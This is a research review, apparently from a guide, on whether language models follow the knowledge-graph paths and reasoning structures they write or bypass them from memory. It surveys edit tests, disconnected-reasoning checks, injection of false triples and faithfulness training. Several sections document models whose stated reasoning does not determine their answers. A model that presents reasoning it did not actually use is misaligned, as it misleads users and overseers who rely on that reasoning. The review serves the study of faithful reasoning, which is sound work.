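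The Porto edit, made here in the graph instead of the written path, is the most informative of these changes because the reasoner should then give a specific new answer that is unlikely to occur by chance. The graph must also contain the triple Porto, *located in*, Portugal. If the model answers "Portugal", its answer depended on the birthplace triple. If it still answers "Poland", deleting *produced in* and asking again would show whether it used that shortcut or its memory. An answer such as "Spain" fits neither idealised model and suggests that the edit had an effect, but that the model didn't follow the new path to its end.

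### Taking the graph away

A model's score without the graph estimates how much it could answer from memory. In *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026) ran this test on 300 claims from FactKG, a benchmark in which a model decides whether the DBpedia graph supports or refutes a claim. They used two general models that were not fine-tuned on graphs. GPT-4o-mini judged 71.67% of the claims correctly without the graph and 84.33% with it, and GPT-4.1-mini went from 74.67% to 84.00%. A model that always answered "refuted" would have scored 59%.

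The no-graph score measures only what a model could do from memory, so changes in individual answers are better evidence of what it did with the graph. With the graph, GPT-4.1-mini corrected 49 of its mistakes but got 21 claims wrong that it had previously judged correctly, so the graph clearly affected its answers. On the 89 multi-hop claims, its accuracy was 73.03% with and without the graph. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt contained only triples one hop from the entities in the claim. If the later links were missing, even perfect reasoning over the graph would not have improved accuracy.

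When the prompt included the graph, every answer cited specific triples, about six on average. The paper takes this as confirmation that the models engaged with the evidence, but a model can also choose its citations after deciding on an answer. Unlike the prompt without the graph, the prompt with it also included ten worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, which may account for some of the gain.

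The test also can't distinguish a model that has memorised the answer "Poland" from one that reaches it by combining facts stored in its weights.

### Both prompts need the same instruction

A mismatch between prompts can reverse a result. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, describes and retracts one such finding. The study tests six general models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, not fine-tuned on graphs, on 125 questions about Wikidata. Each question comes with a graph of about 50 triples, made up of the answer path and true facts about nearby entities. A strict prompt tells the model to answer using only the supplied facts and to list the triples it used, while a permissive prompt also lets it use its own knowledge. The F1 scores measure word overlap between the model's answer and the reference.

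In the original comparison, models with the graph received the strict prompt, while models without it were told to answer to the best of their knowledge, so only the latter were free to use their memory. Under these different prompts, the graph appeared to lower F1 by 0.082 on three-hop questions and by 0.338 on four-hop questions. When both groups received the strict prompt, the graph raised F1 by 0.268 at three hops and by 0.147 at four, although the four-hop result rests on 12 questions and could be due to chance.

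The instruction alone has a large effect. With no facts in the prompt, the models scored 0.299 when they could answer freely and 0.035 when they were told to use only the supplied facts. An experimenter who changes the graph and the instruction together can't tell which of them changed the answers, so the instruction needs to stay the same when the graph changes.

The choice of instruction depends on the purpose. Under the strict instruction, a low score without a graph mostly shows that the model followed it, so the score is weak evidence of what the model remembers. Estimating memory requires the permissive instruction both with and without the graph. Canedo didn't run the permissive prompt without a graph, so it is unknown whether a graph helps on the longest questions when the model may also use its memory. In the closest available comparison, where the prompts still differ, F1 on the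 12 four-hop questions was 0.545 without the graph and 0.425 with it. Only four of those 12 graphs contained the full answer.

Prompts being compared also have to ask for the same answer format. The strict prompt requires a line beginning "Answer:", while the permissive prompt lets the model write freely. The scoring program used a separate rule to find answers in free text. When the graph was correct, the strict instruction seemed to lower F1 by 0.045 with that rule switched on, but to raise it by 0.039 on the same responses with the rule switched off. Canedo therefore reports no estimate for this effect.

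### Replacing the surroundings, then the path

Canedo also left the answer path in place and replaced 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the triples off the path with triples from another question's graph, keeping the total number the same. Four of the models answered every question under the strict prompt. Replacing all the triples off the path changed F1 by 0.003 across all questions and by 0.015 on the 48 that the models couldn't answer without a graph. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. The path took up 23 of the 50 triples on average, so even the most heavily altered prompts were still about half relevant.

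This result can't distinguish the reasoner from the memoriser, because neither needs the surrounding triples. It is a useful control because it shows that irrelevant material doesn't by itself reduce accuracy. It is also weak evidence against shortcuts. In the Glass Harbour graph, the same replacement would remove *produced in*. A model that depended on such triples should have become less accurate, unless it used the gold path instead once they were gone.

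Replacing the whole graph, including the path, with another question's graph lowered F1 from 0.627 to 0.231 under the permissive prompt and from 0.579 to 0.005 under the strict one. The strict score was close to zero because the models declined to answer. Under the permissive prompt, they scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on those they couldn't, so almost all of the remaining accuracy came from memory.

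The models lost the correct facts when they were given the unrelated graph, so the fall from 0.627 to 0.231 doesn't show that this graph suppressed what they remembered. Measuring suppression would require a comparison with no graph at all, and the nearest available figure is the 0.299 from the prompt that let models answer freely. GPT-5 did better with an unrelated graph than with none (0.387 against 0.334), while Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped to 0.027.

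A model fine-tuned on the graph's own triples would remember many more of the relevant facts, so it might keep more of its accuracy under the permissive prompt. An unrelated graph contains nothing about Ana Ruiz that could contradict what the model remembers. The experimenter has to edit a fact to see whether the model follows the graph or its memory when they disagree.

### Splitting the path

A model may need the facts on the path and still not link them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, call this disconnected reasoning. In their example, which uses text passages, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. One passage dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. If no other passage gives a date for a country's independence, a model can answer "India"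 without finding out when the Cold War began.

Their test for a question with two supporting facts works as follows:

1. Delete one fact, ask the question, and record the answer and the model's confidence in it.
2. Put that fact back, delete the other one, and ask again.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers. If it is correct, the model can answer without ever seeing the two facts together.

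With more than two facts, the experimenter tries every way of dividing them into two groups, and a correct answer from any division counts. The three-hop path for Glass Harbour has three divisions. In one, the model is given where Ana Ruiz was born and which country Lodz is in, but not who directed the film. It might still answer "Poland" because Ana Ruiz is the only person in the graph with a birthplace. The test also detects the *produced in* shortcut, which stays in the graph throughout because it is not one of the supporting facts.

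Trivedi and colleagues applied the test to XLNet, then a leading language model, on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need two passages. XLNet scored an answer F1 of 71.9, but only 17.5 of those points required linking the facts. A much simpler network got about as many points from linking, so most of XLNet's advantage came from being better at disconnected reasoning.

The test shows what a model can do with separated facts, which may differ from what it does when it has them all. A memorised answer would also pass, so the test doesn't distinguish memory from cues in the text. It is still a useful check on path training.

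Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu (2023) ran that check in *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA*. They fine-tuned some T5 models on HotpotQA to write only the answer, and others to first write the titles and facts that lead to it. On the ordinary questions, the large versions of both had an F1 of about 79. With the facts separated, where a lower score means less disconnected reasoning, the model that wrote only answers scored 53.5 and the one that wrote paths scored 48.8. Training on paths reduced disconnected reasoning by less than five points and left most of it in place. Giving the model a map of the links between passages reduced the score a little further, to 45.7.

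In one of their examples, the question is which creature of American folklore became notorious in 1964. The gold path goes from Bigfoot to the Dewey Lake Monster. The path-writing model started from Chessie, a sea monster, and still gave the right answer. The model with the map of links wrote the correct path but then wrongly answered "Bigfoot".

Changing the training data had a larger effect. Trivedi and colleagues added versions of each question with some supporting facts missing, and gave credit only if the model recognised that these versions lacked sufficient evidence. This lowered the F1 that a model could get without linking facts by 19 points. Path training could similarly include graphs without the birthplace triple and teach the model to say that the evidence is incomplete.

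### Altering every triple

Some earlier systems kept their accuracy even when the graph no longer made sense. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested models that used a graph to answer commonsense questions or recommend products. They trained each model on the true graph, froze its weights, and then altered every triple.

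They altered the graph in four simple ways: swapping the relations of two triples, replacing a relation with the least plausible one available, connecting a triple to an entity that had not been a neighbour, and deleting all but ten triples in the whole graph. In the Glass Harbour graph, changing a relation might produce "Ana Ruiz, *produced in*, Lodz". A fifth method used reinforcement learning to find implausible relations that kept the model's accuracy high.

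Raman and colleagues report that extensively altering the knowledge graph could leave performance almost unchanged. They conclude that a gain from adding a graph doesn't show that a model reads the triples as a person would. Their results also cast doubt on the models' explanations, which were based on the paths given the most weight.

The reinforcement learning results are weaker evidence than the simple alterations, because reinforcement learning searches for altered graphs on which the model still does well. Its success shows only that such graphs exist. However, the commonsense models also had a separate component that read the question and the answer options, so they could bypass the graph. They also didn't write paths, so they are a poor guide to how a language model that does would behave.

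### Changing the answer in the graph

*Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Dell'Oro's 2026 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, applies gentler edits to systems that do write paths. It uses 1,462 questions from WebQSP and replaces the name of each correct answer wherever it appears in the graph. In three versions, the change is slight, significant or comical. For example, Benjamin Franklin becomes "Thomas Washington", "Yi Zhou" or "Benjamjam Franklerford". A fourth version replaces most answers with meaningless eight-character strings.

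An answer is adherent if it matches the altered graph, resistant if it matches the original answer, and incorrect if it matches neither. On the unaltered graph, every correct answer counts as adherent, so no answer can be resistant.

Reasoning on Graphs and Graph-constrained Reasoning both used fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters to write the paths. A general model, GPT-4.1-nano, then read the paths and wrote the answer. Its prompt included an instruction to rely solely on the paths and a warning that the answer might seem incorrect or incomprehensible.

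| Graph | Reasoning on Graphs: adherent | Resistant | Incorrect | Graph-constrained Reasoning: adherent | Resistant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | – | 20% | 87% | – | 13% |
| Slight change | 50% | 21% | 30% | 64% | 10% | 26% |
| Significant change | 39% | 20% | 41% | 52% | 11% | 37% |
| Comical change | 42% | 25% | 33% | 63% | 10% | 27% |
| Meaningless strings | 7% | 35% | 58% | 24% | 21% | 55% |

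The resistant answers are the clearest sign of memory. The edit removed the original name of the answer, so the model must have produced it from memory or guessed it from other names in the graph. Memory could supply many of the answers, since GPT-4.1-nano answered 58% of the questions correctly without any graph. The true figure is probably higher, because when Dell'Oro inspected 100 of the answers marked wrong, 44 were acceptable ones that the reference had left out or got wrong.

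Most of the failures occurred when GPT-4.1-nano, a general model, wrote the answer, because it didn't always use what the fine-tuned planner in Reasoning on Graphs had found. The planner takes only the question as input, so the edits didn't affect it, and it produced at least one correct path for 87% of the questions in every version. On the altered graphs, between 76% and 86% of the system's failures came after the planner had found a correct path. Leaving out the questions without a correct path raised adherence to significant changes only from 39% to 45%.

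A larger model wasn't clearly better. When Reasoning on Graphs supplied paths ending in meaningless strings, the full GPT-4.1 still gave the original answer 57% of the time on a subset of 86 questions. The smaller model did so 35% of the time on the full set.

Think-on-Graph, in which a general model explores the graph step by step, did worst. With GPT-4.1-nano, it found no path for 77% of the original questions. On the altered graphs, when it found a path, at most 4% of its answers were adherent and 29% to 47% were resistant. The thesis concludes that the method is unreliable, and the missing paths support that. The resistance is harder to interpret, because in Think-on-Graph the model was prompted to use the triples "and your knowledge", while the other two systems had to rely on the paths alone. The same kind of mismatch led to Canedo's retraction.

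The edits are also a weaker test than the Porto edit. If "Slovakia" replaces "Poland" everywhere in the Glass Harbour graph, the gold path and the *produced in* shortcut both lead to Slovakia. A model that takes the shortcut, or copies the last name on any path, will count as adherent. An adherent answer is good evidence that the model used the graph, but doesn't show that it followed the right path. Changing the bridge entity would test this, because the birthplace path would then lead to Portugal and the shortcut to Poland.

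### Adding false triples beside true ones

Canedo cites a fall in the F1 of Reasoning on Graphs from 70% to 38% under adversarial triples. The figures come from *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which added up to 20 false triples for each WebQSP question to graphs that already averaged more than 4,000. The false triples led to plausible wrong answers, and all the true triples stayed in place. Here the system's own fine-tuned model wrote the answers, so this tests a model fine-tuned on graph paths more directly than the thesis does.

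| Reasoning on Graphs, WebQSP | Original graph | With false triples |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 70.34 | 38.06 |
| Precision | 74.00 | 34.16 |
| Recall | 76.06 | 63.86 |
| At least one correct answer | 85.87% | 75.61% |

Precision fell far more than recall. The system still gave at least one correct answer to three quarters of the questions, but it listed wrong answers alongside the correct ones. Random changes of the same size lowered F1 only to 67.38, so the larger fall depended on false triples that led to believable answers.

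The low F1 is evidence that the model was using the graph, because a pure memoriser would have kept its score of 70. If the Glass Harbour graph listed both Lodz and Porto as Ana Ruiz's birthplace, a model that answered "Poland or Portugal" would be following the graph correctly. The low F1 also shows that the system can't tell false triples from true ones, which is a serious weakness in practice but a different problem from ignoring the evidence.

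The system didn't repeat everything it retrieved. In one example, about the languages of the country that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government post, it retrieved paths to Spanish and to five false answers. Its answer included Spanish, Italian, German and French but left out Portuguese and Dutch. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have implicit preferences about which content to use. Memory could be one source of those preferences, although the example doesn't show this.

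Zhao and colleagues also gave the same retrieved paths to other models. The fine-tuned model lost 32.28 points of F1, and the five general models lost between 18.22 and 24.69. They conclude that models with stronger graph skills are more sensitive to false triples. But the fine-tuned model started from a higher score. It lost 46% of that score, while an ordinary Llama 2 chat model of the same size lost 44% of its own, so fine-tuning may have made little difference to how easily false triples misled the model.

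Graph-constrained Reasoning lost much less, falling from 71.07 to 63.94. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because a general model, GPT-3.5, chose its final answers. That can't be the main reason, since GPT-3.5 lost 36% of its F1 when it read the paths from Reasoning on Graphs. The two systems probably differ more in which paths they pass to the model that chooses the answers. The experimenters also used the planner from Reasoning on Graphs to decide where to add the false triples, which may have made the test harder for that system than for the others.

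### When resisting a false fact is sensible

In any test that contradicts a model's memory, an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the model used the path. If Ana Ruiz was born in Lodz, a model that reads "Porto" and still answers "Poland" is correct. It may have followed the path, detected the error and rejected it, as many users would want, or it may have recalled the answer without using the path.

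One way to stop a model from answering from memory is to replace real names with invented ones, but the renaming has to be complete. Dell'Oro's version with meaningless strings changed only the answer, so the model could still recall the original answer from the question. Half of the answers were still the original ones among questions that GPT-4.1-nano had answered correctly without a graph and for which Reasoning on Graphs found a correct path. To rule out memory in the Glass Harbour example, an experimenter would have to consistently rename the film in the question and every entity in the graph.

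Renaming also removes information that a reasoner can legitimately use. A name like "Lodz" helps a model recognise that an entity is a city. Graph-constrained Reasoning found a correct path for 95% of questions with the original answers, but for only 85% when meaningless strings replaced them, although the links in the graph were the same. Invented names that look like ordinary names should do less damage than strings of characters. A model can still fail for other reasons. *ImplicitHop* found that long chains are hard to follow without written reasoning, even when all the facts are in the prompt.

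The larger drawback of renaming is that it tests whether a model can use the graph when it has no alternative, not whether it does so when it could answer from memory. A model may correctly trace an invented film to an invented country, yet answer "Poland" from memory once the film is called Glass Harbour again.

The other reply is to tell the model to treat the graph as true, or to use nothing else. Resisting the edited fact is then no longer sensible because it violates the instruction. But models don't always comply, as the resistant answers in the thesis show. In Canedo's study, the strict prompt also made models decline to answer when the graph was unrelated to the question. The results also apply only to prompts that contain the instruction. A model fine-tuned with one fixed prompt may react unpredictably to an extra sentence, and its users may never include that sentence.

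Running the Porto edit with and without the instruction to treat the graph as true would help separate the two explanations. If the model answers "Poland" without the instruction but "Portugal" with it, the model can follow the edited path but normally favours what it remembers. If it answers "Poland" both times, a bypass is more likely, although the model may instead have read the path and ignored the instruction.

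## Editing the path the model has written

A model can follow an edited graph and still ignore the path it writes, because it can take the answer straight from the triples. To test whether the model uses the path, an experimenter keeps the question and the graph the same, changes the path in the model's reply, and asks for the answer again. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, proposes this kind of check for written reasoning in general. In the Glass Harbour example, the experimenter replaces Lodz with Porto and Poland with Portugal in the path. The model then receives the original prompt, followed by the edited path as if it had written it, and adds only the answer. If it uses the path, the answer should now be "Portugal".

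In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov and colleagues choose tasks in which a fixed rule computes the answer from an intermediate structure, such as a checklist or a query. Each edit to the structure therefore implies exactly one new answer. For a path, the rule is to take the last entity as the answer.

### Consistency before and after the edit

Let m be the structure the model writes, y the model's answer, and C(m) the answer the rule computes from m. After the edit, the structure is m* and the model's new answer is y*.

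```
F_ID     = share of questions where y = C(m)
F_OOD    = share of questions where y* = C(m*)
F_Strong = share of questions where y = C(m) and y* = C(m*)
gap      = F_ID − F_Strong
```

ID stands for in-distribution and OOD for out-of-distribution. The edited structure is called out-of-distribution because the model didn't produce it. None of the scores depends on whether the structure or the answer is correct.

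Suppose an experimenter runs the test on ten questions about film directors:

| Questions | Answer matches the path before the edit | Answer matches the path after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 1 | No | No |

F_ID is 8/10, F_OOD is 7/10 and F_Strong is 6/10. F_Strong is 2/10 lower than F_ID because on two questions the model agreed with its own path but not with the edited one. The Glass Harbour question would be one of them if the model repeated "Poland".

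A gap can appear without any bypass. If a model always works from the structure but makes a random mistake one time in five, its F_ID and F_OOD are both 0.8. It gets both answers right only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so the gap is 0.16. A model with a bypass would tend to give answers that match its own structure but not the edited one, so its F_OOD would be lower than its F_ID. The difference between those two scores is therefore better evidence of bypass than the gap.

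### Twelve models and four kinds of structure

Somov and colleagues tested 12 general instruction-following models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them on graphs or tables. They used four benchmarks:

- In RiceChem, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking checklist items true or false and counting the true ones.
- In AVeriTeC, it checks a claim by answering a few yes-or-no questions about the evidence.
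- In TabFact, it checks a statement about a table by writing a query.
- In CRUXEval, it predicts the output of a short Python function by listing the value of each variable line by line.

In one RiceChem example, the model marks seven items true and gives a grade of 7. When the experimenters change one item to false, the model correctly lowers the grade to 6. The table averages the published scores over all 12 models.

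| Benchmark | F_ID | F_OOD | F_Strong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The paper reports a slightly smaller gap than these averages, around 18 to 23 points on the three benchmarks other than TabFact. On RiceChem, F_OOD is only five points below F_ID, so random miscounting could explain most of the gap. The falls of about 15 points on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval are harder to explain that way.

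The clearest case is the largest model, Qwen3-235B, on CRUXEval. Its answers matched its own traces 74% of the time but the edited traces only 17% of the time. For the smallest Qwen model, both figures were 26%. Somov and colleagues suggest that a model that is good at reading code could compute the output without the trace, because the function was still in the prompt. This explanation also fits AVeriTeC, where models averaged 82% accuracy without writing a checklist.

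TabFact is the closest of the four to this subject. To check the statement that Glass Harbour came out after 2010, a model might write this query:

```
greater{hop{filter_eq{all_rows; title; Glass Harbour}; year}; 2010}=True
```

The query finds the film's row, reads the year, and compares it with 2010. An experimenter could replace *greater* with *less*, which would reverse the result without changing the table.

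On TabFact, models' answers agreed with their own queries only 29% of the time, so there was little agreement for the edit to remove. It removed about a quarter of it, a similar proportion to RiceChem, so TabFact's small gap doesn't show that models rely on their queries more than on other structures. The average F_OOD of 0.48 is also about what a model would get by guessing between true and false, though Qwen3-235B did better, at 0.77.

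The low F_ID probably comes from faulty queries. When a program ran the queries in a later experiment, the models' average accuracy was 28%, far below what guessing would give, so many of the queries or program calls must have been unusable.

### Corrupting and correcting edits

The experimenters introduced an error into the model's structure if it was correct, and replaced it with the reference version if it was wrong. Most models followed the corrupting edits more often than the correcting ones. The difference was clearest on RiceChem and TabFact and smallest on AVeriTeC. This matters to someone who corrects a wrong birthplace in a written path to improve the answer.

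Somov and colleagues conclude that editing a structure disrupts a right answer more reliably than it repairs a wrong one. But the two kinds of edit apply to different questions. Correcting edits are used only where the model's own structure was wrong, and those questions are probably harder. A correcting edit can also change several items at once, while a corrupting edit may change only one. It would be fairer to corrupt a structure, then restore it, and measure both responses on the same question.

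### Letting a tool compute the answer

The main objection to these results is that a model may read the edited structure but fail to compute the answer from it. In one of the paper's RiceChem examples, the model marks four items true but gives a grade of 6. The paper treats the checklist as supporting 6, although the prompt awards one point for each true item.

To remove this difficulty, Somov and colleagues gave eight of the models a tool that applies the rule. The model writes the structure and passes it to the tool, whose result counts as the answer. After an edit, the model only has to pass on the edited structure. For Glass Harbour, it would pass the path that includes Porto to a tool that returns "Portugal".

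With the tool, the gap fell below 0.03 in most combinations of model and benchmark. The exceptions were mainly small models that struggled to write a proper tool call, such as Gemma 2 2B, whose gap on RiceChem was still 0.26. The size of the improvement on AVeriTeC is uncertain because the paper gives two sets of starting figures. The original gap is 0.63 for Qwen3-8B and 0.62 for Qwen3-1.7B in the section on tools, but 0.41 and 0.17 in the main results.

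The result shows that models can copy an edited structure when told to, but not why they failed to follow the structure before. The paper attributes much of the original gap to the difficulty of computation, but describes the failure on CRUXEval as "active bypass rather than computational inability". The disappearance of the gap is compatible with either explanation, because the tool does the computation and the model, which no longer chooses the answer, has no opportunity to bypass the structure.

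Two further checks would help to distinguish a bypass from a miscalculation. The first is to count how often the model repeats its original answer after an edit, which suggests a bypass, and how often it gives some third answer, which suggests a miscalculation. The second is to show the model the edited structure without the original question. If it then computes the right answer, difficulty is a poor explanation for its earlier failure.

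Using tools also means that mistakes in the structure can affect the answer. Average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval, and rose by one point on RiceChem. Falcon 3 7B judged 86% of TabFact statements correctly without writing a query, but only 20% when a program ran its queries.

Some systems for knowledge graphs already work this way. In *The Path Matters*, a program carries out each step the model selects, and the end of the path counts as the answer, so the model can't write a path to Portugal and answer "Poland". However, the model can still use a memorised answer to choose its steps.

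### When the evidence contradicts the edited path

After the Porto edit, the path conflicts with the graph, which still lists Lodz as Ana Ruiz's birthplace. A model that answers "Poland" may have reread the graph and used Lodz instead of Porto. It would then fail the test for a reasonable choice, much as a model may reasonably not use a false fact in an edited graph.

Where the path appears in the prompt strongly affects this choice. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, used multi-hop questions about text and models not fine-tuned on graphs. They changed the answer in the supporting passages, had the model reason from the changed version, and then restored the original passages. They also did the reverse. The model received its outdated reasoning either as its own unfinished reply or in a new message that also contained the evidence.

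On HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b followed the current evidence in 24.0% of conflicts when the reasoning was in its own reply, and in 78.0% when the same reasoning was in a new message. Across three models and two benchmarks, the new message raised the rate by 29.9 to 60.6 points. Part of the increase came from the order of the text, because the new message put the evidence last.

An experimenter could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on where the edited path is placed. The model will often seem to depend on the path if it is in the model's own reply, as in *Breaking the Chain*, but to ignore it if it is in a new message. When the reasoning agreed with the evidence, though, it helped about as much in either place. For gpt-oss-20b on HotpotQA, it added 4.7 points of accuracy in both. Li and colleagues conclude that benefiting from reasoning and deferring to it when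 it conflicts with the evidence are separate properties.

A model may also notice the error and correct it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step of a correct solution, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. They called the result error propagation if the model followed the false step to a wrong answer, self-correction if it explicitly fixed the error, and silent bypass if it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. For Gemma 2 9B, errors propagated in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), 22.3% on MMLU (a general knowledge test), and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (harder reasoning tasks).

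In the first of those comparisons, the easy problems also had a different kind of edit. When Jia and Mu used numerical edits on multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, the rate was 64.5%, so difficulty seems to matter more than the type of edit. A low F_OOD on easy graph questions may therefore be a poor guide to harder ones. The other two categories are less reliable. The share of recoveries counted as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions given to the model that classified the results.

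### Stronger instructions and preference training

The standard prompt in *Breaking the Chain* didn't mention that someone might change the structure. Somov and colleagues also tried a prompt that mentioned this and told the model to prioritise the structure, and a stronger one that called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH".

They also trained two models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. In each pair, the preferred reply followed the edited structure and the rejected reply kept the original answer.

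| Benchmark and model | F_Strong: standard prompt | Strongest instruction | Preference training | Accuracy: standard prompt | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem, Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| RiceChem, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| AVeriTeC, Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| AVeriTeC, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
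| TabFact, Qwen3-8B | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| TabFact, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| CRUXEval, Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| CRUXEval, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

Instructions had inconsistent effects on these two models but worked better on some larger ones. On AVeriTeC, the strongest instruction raised F_Strong from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama 3.1 70B. Those models could evidently follow an edited checklist but often didn't by default. But Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 40% to zero. There are only two possible verdicts, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in the required form.

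Preference training gave more consistent gains, but most were small. On AVeriTeC, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.92 and its F_ID from 0.72 to 0.93, while F_Strong slipped from 0.31 to 0.29. Among cases where the model's original answer matched its own checklist, the share where its new answer matched the edited checklist fell from 43% before training to 31% afterwards. The model's verdicts agreed with its own checklists much more often, but they were no more responsive to changes in the checklist. This may be because the model learned to judge the claims directly, although the training pairs rewarded the opposite.

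An earlier paper, *SCOTT* (2023), uses the same idea. It has a teacher model write a justification for a deliberately wrong answer, then trains a smaller model to give that answer when it reads the justification. A keyword marks these examples, so the smaller model could learn to follow the reasoning only when the keyword is present. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, instead restrict the direct route from the prompt to the answer during reinforcement learning, for example by blocking the model's attention to parts of its input. They report that answers then depended more on the written reasoning in arithmetic and coding tasks.

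Ordinary fine-tuning can have the opposite effect. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) found that, after fine-tuning on a commonsense benchmark and a medical one, Llama 3 8B was generally more likely to keep its answer when its reasoning was cut short. GPT-4 changed little.

### Models fine-tuned on gold computation graphs

The models in *Breaking the Chain* had no training on reference structures before the test. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, applied the same edit test to models with such training. They fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to turn a problem into a computation graph, in which each node is either a number from the problem or an operation on earlier nodes. For example, someone sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May:

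```
april = 48
two   = 2
may   = april / two
total = april + may
```

A program can run the graph and get 72. In the faithfulness experiments, the model also outputs its own answer after the graph, so there are two answers to compare. GPT-4o wrote the gold graphs for the arithmetic problems, and the researchers checked that each one produced the right answer.

After supervised fine-tuning on these graphs, the models went through reinforcement learning. The reward depended on whether the graph was valid, whether its result was correct, and how many of its node values also occurred in the gold graph. It also included 3 points for a correct stated answer and another 3 if the stated answer matched the graph's result.

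To make memorised answers wrong, Senatorov and colleagues kept the problems from GSM8K but redefined the four arithmetic operators and explained the new definitions in the prompt. If *a* + *b* meant *a* + *b* − 2 and division stayed the same, the graph above would give 70. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on this version, called GSM8k+, and on three other benchmarks. iGSM contains computer-generated arithmetic problems, MATH contains competition problems, and ProofWriter asks whether a statement follows from given facts and rules.

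| Benchmark | Two examples in the prompt: graph correct | Stated answer correct | After both training stages: graph correct | Stated answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k+ | 10.79% | 21.22% | 44.29% | 0.20% |
| iGSM | 5.17% | 56.53% | 67.93% | 67.63% |
| MATH | 13.65% | 89.06% | 29.37% | 29.82% |
| ProofWriter | 82.75% | 92.35% | 98.91% | 97.76% |

On GSM8k+, the trained model's graphs gave the right result 44.29% of the time, but its stated answers were right only 0.20% of the time. Those stated answers matched the original GSM8K answers 42.0% of the time. F_Strong on GSM8k+ was zero for all four models. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model writes a good graph but takes its answer from a separate, memorised source. Their contamination test supports this, since it flagged 28.2% of GSM8K problems as familiar to Qwen3-4B, compared with 1.3% for an older model trained before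 the benchmark existed.

The result shows that the stated answer doesn't come from running the graph with the new operators. It is weaker evidence that the model recalled the answer, because a model that ignored the new definitions and did ordinary arithmetic would also get the original answer. It could do this by reading its own graph and treating + as ordinary addition. The similarity of the two figures, 44.29% and 42.0%, fits that explanation well, since a graph with the right structure gives one answer under the new definitions and the original answer under the old ones. Changing the numbers in the problems would rule out recall. Editing the graph and checking the answer against ordinary arithmetic would show whether the model was using the graph.

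The fine-tuning data may be another cause. Qwen3-4B stated the right new answer 21.22% of the time with two examples in the prompt, but only 0.51% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. That is odd if the training answers used the new operators, as the paper says they did. Original answers left in the training data by mistake would produce such a drop. Reinforcement learning would then have had little chance to fix the problem, because a model that almost never states an answer matching its graph is almost never rewarded for one.

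On the other benchmarks, training brought the graph and the stated answer much closer together. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 89.06% of the MATH problems although only 13.65% of its graphs were right, so it was plainly getting most answers some other way. After training, the two accuracies were almost equal, at about 30%. Training seems to have tied the answer to the graph, but also to have removed a much better way of solving the problems. Even with nearly equal accuracies, the model's stated answer differed from its graph's result on 31% of MATH problems.

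Average F_Strong across the four models rose from 2.1% with prompting alone to 48.2% after training on iGSM, from 1.7% to 40.2% on MATH, and from 28.8% to 52.4% on ProofWriter. For Qwen3-4B, most of the improvement came from consistency before the edit:

| Qwen3-4B | F_ID | F_OOD | F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGSM, two examples | 6.38% | 64.56% | 1.09% |
| iGSM, after training | 90.44% | 64.69% | 48.32% |
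| MATH, two examples | 14.78% | 41.57% | 0.99% |
| MATH, after training | 69.02% | 54.07% | 37.64% |

On iGSM, training left F_OOD unchanged, so the model followed edited graphs no more often than before, although Senatorov and colleagues interpret the higher F_Strong as a sign that edits change the answer more reliably after training. A rise in F_ID was to be expected because the reward for agreement between answer and graph trained it directly. The trained model's iGSM scores are also hard to reconcile. If 90.44% of questions pass before the edit and 64.69% pass after it, at least 55.13% must pass both times, but the paper reports 48.32%. The three scores presumably cover different sets of questions.

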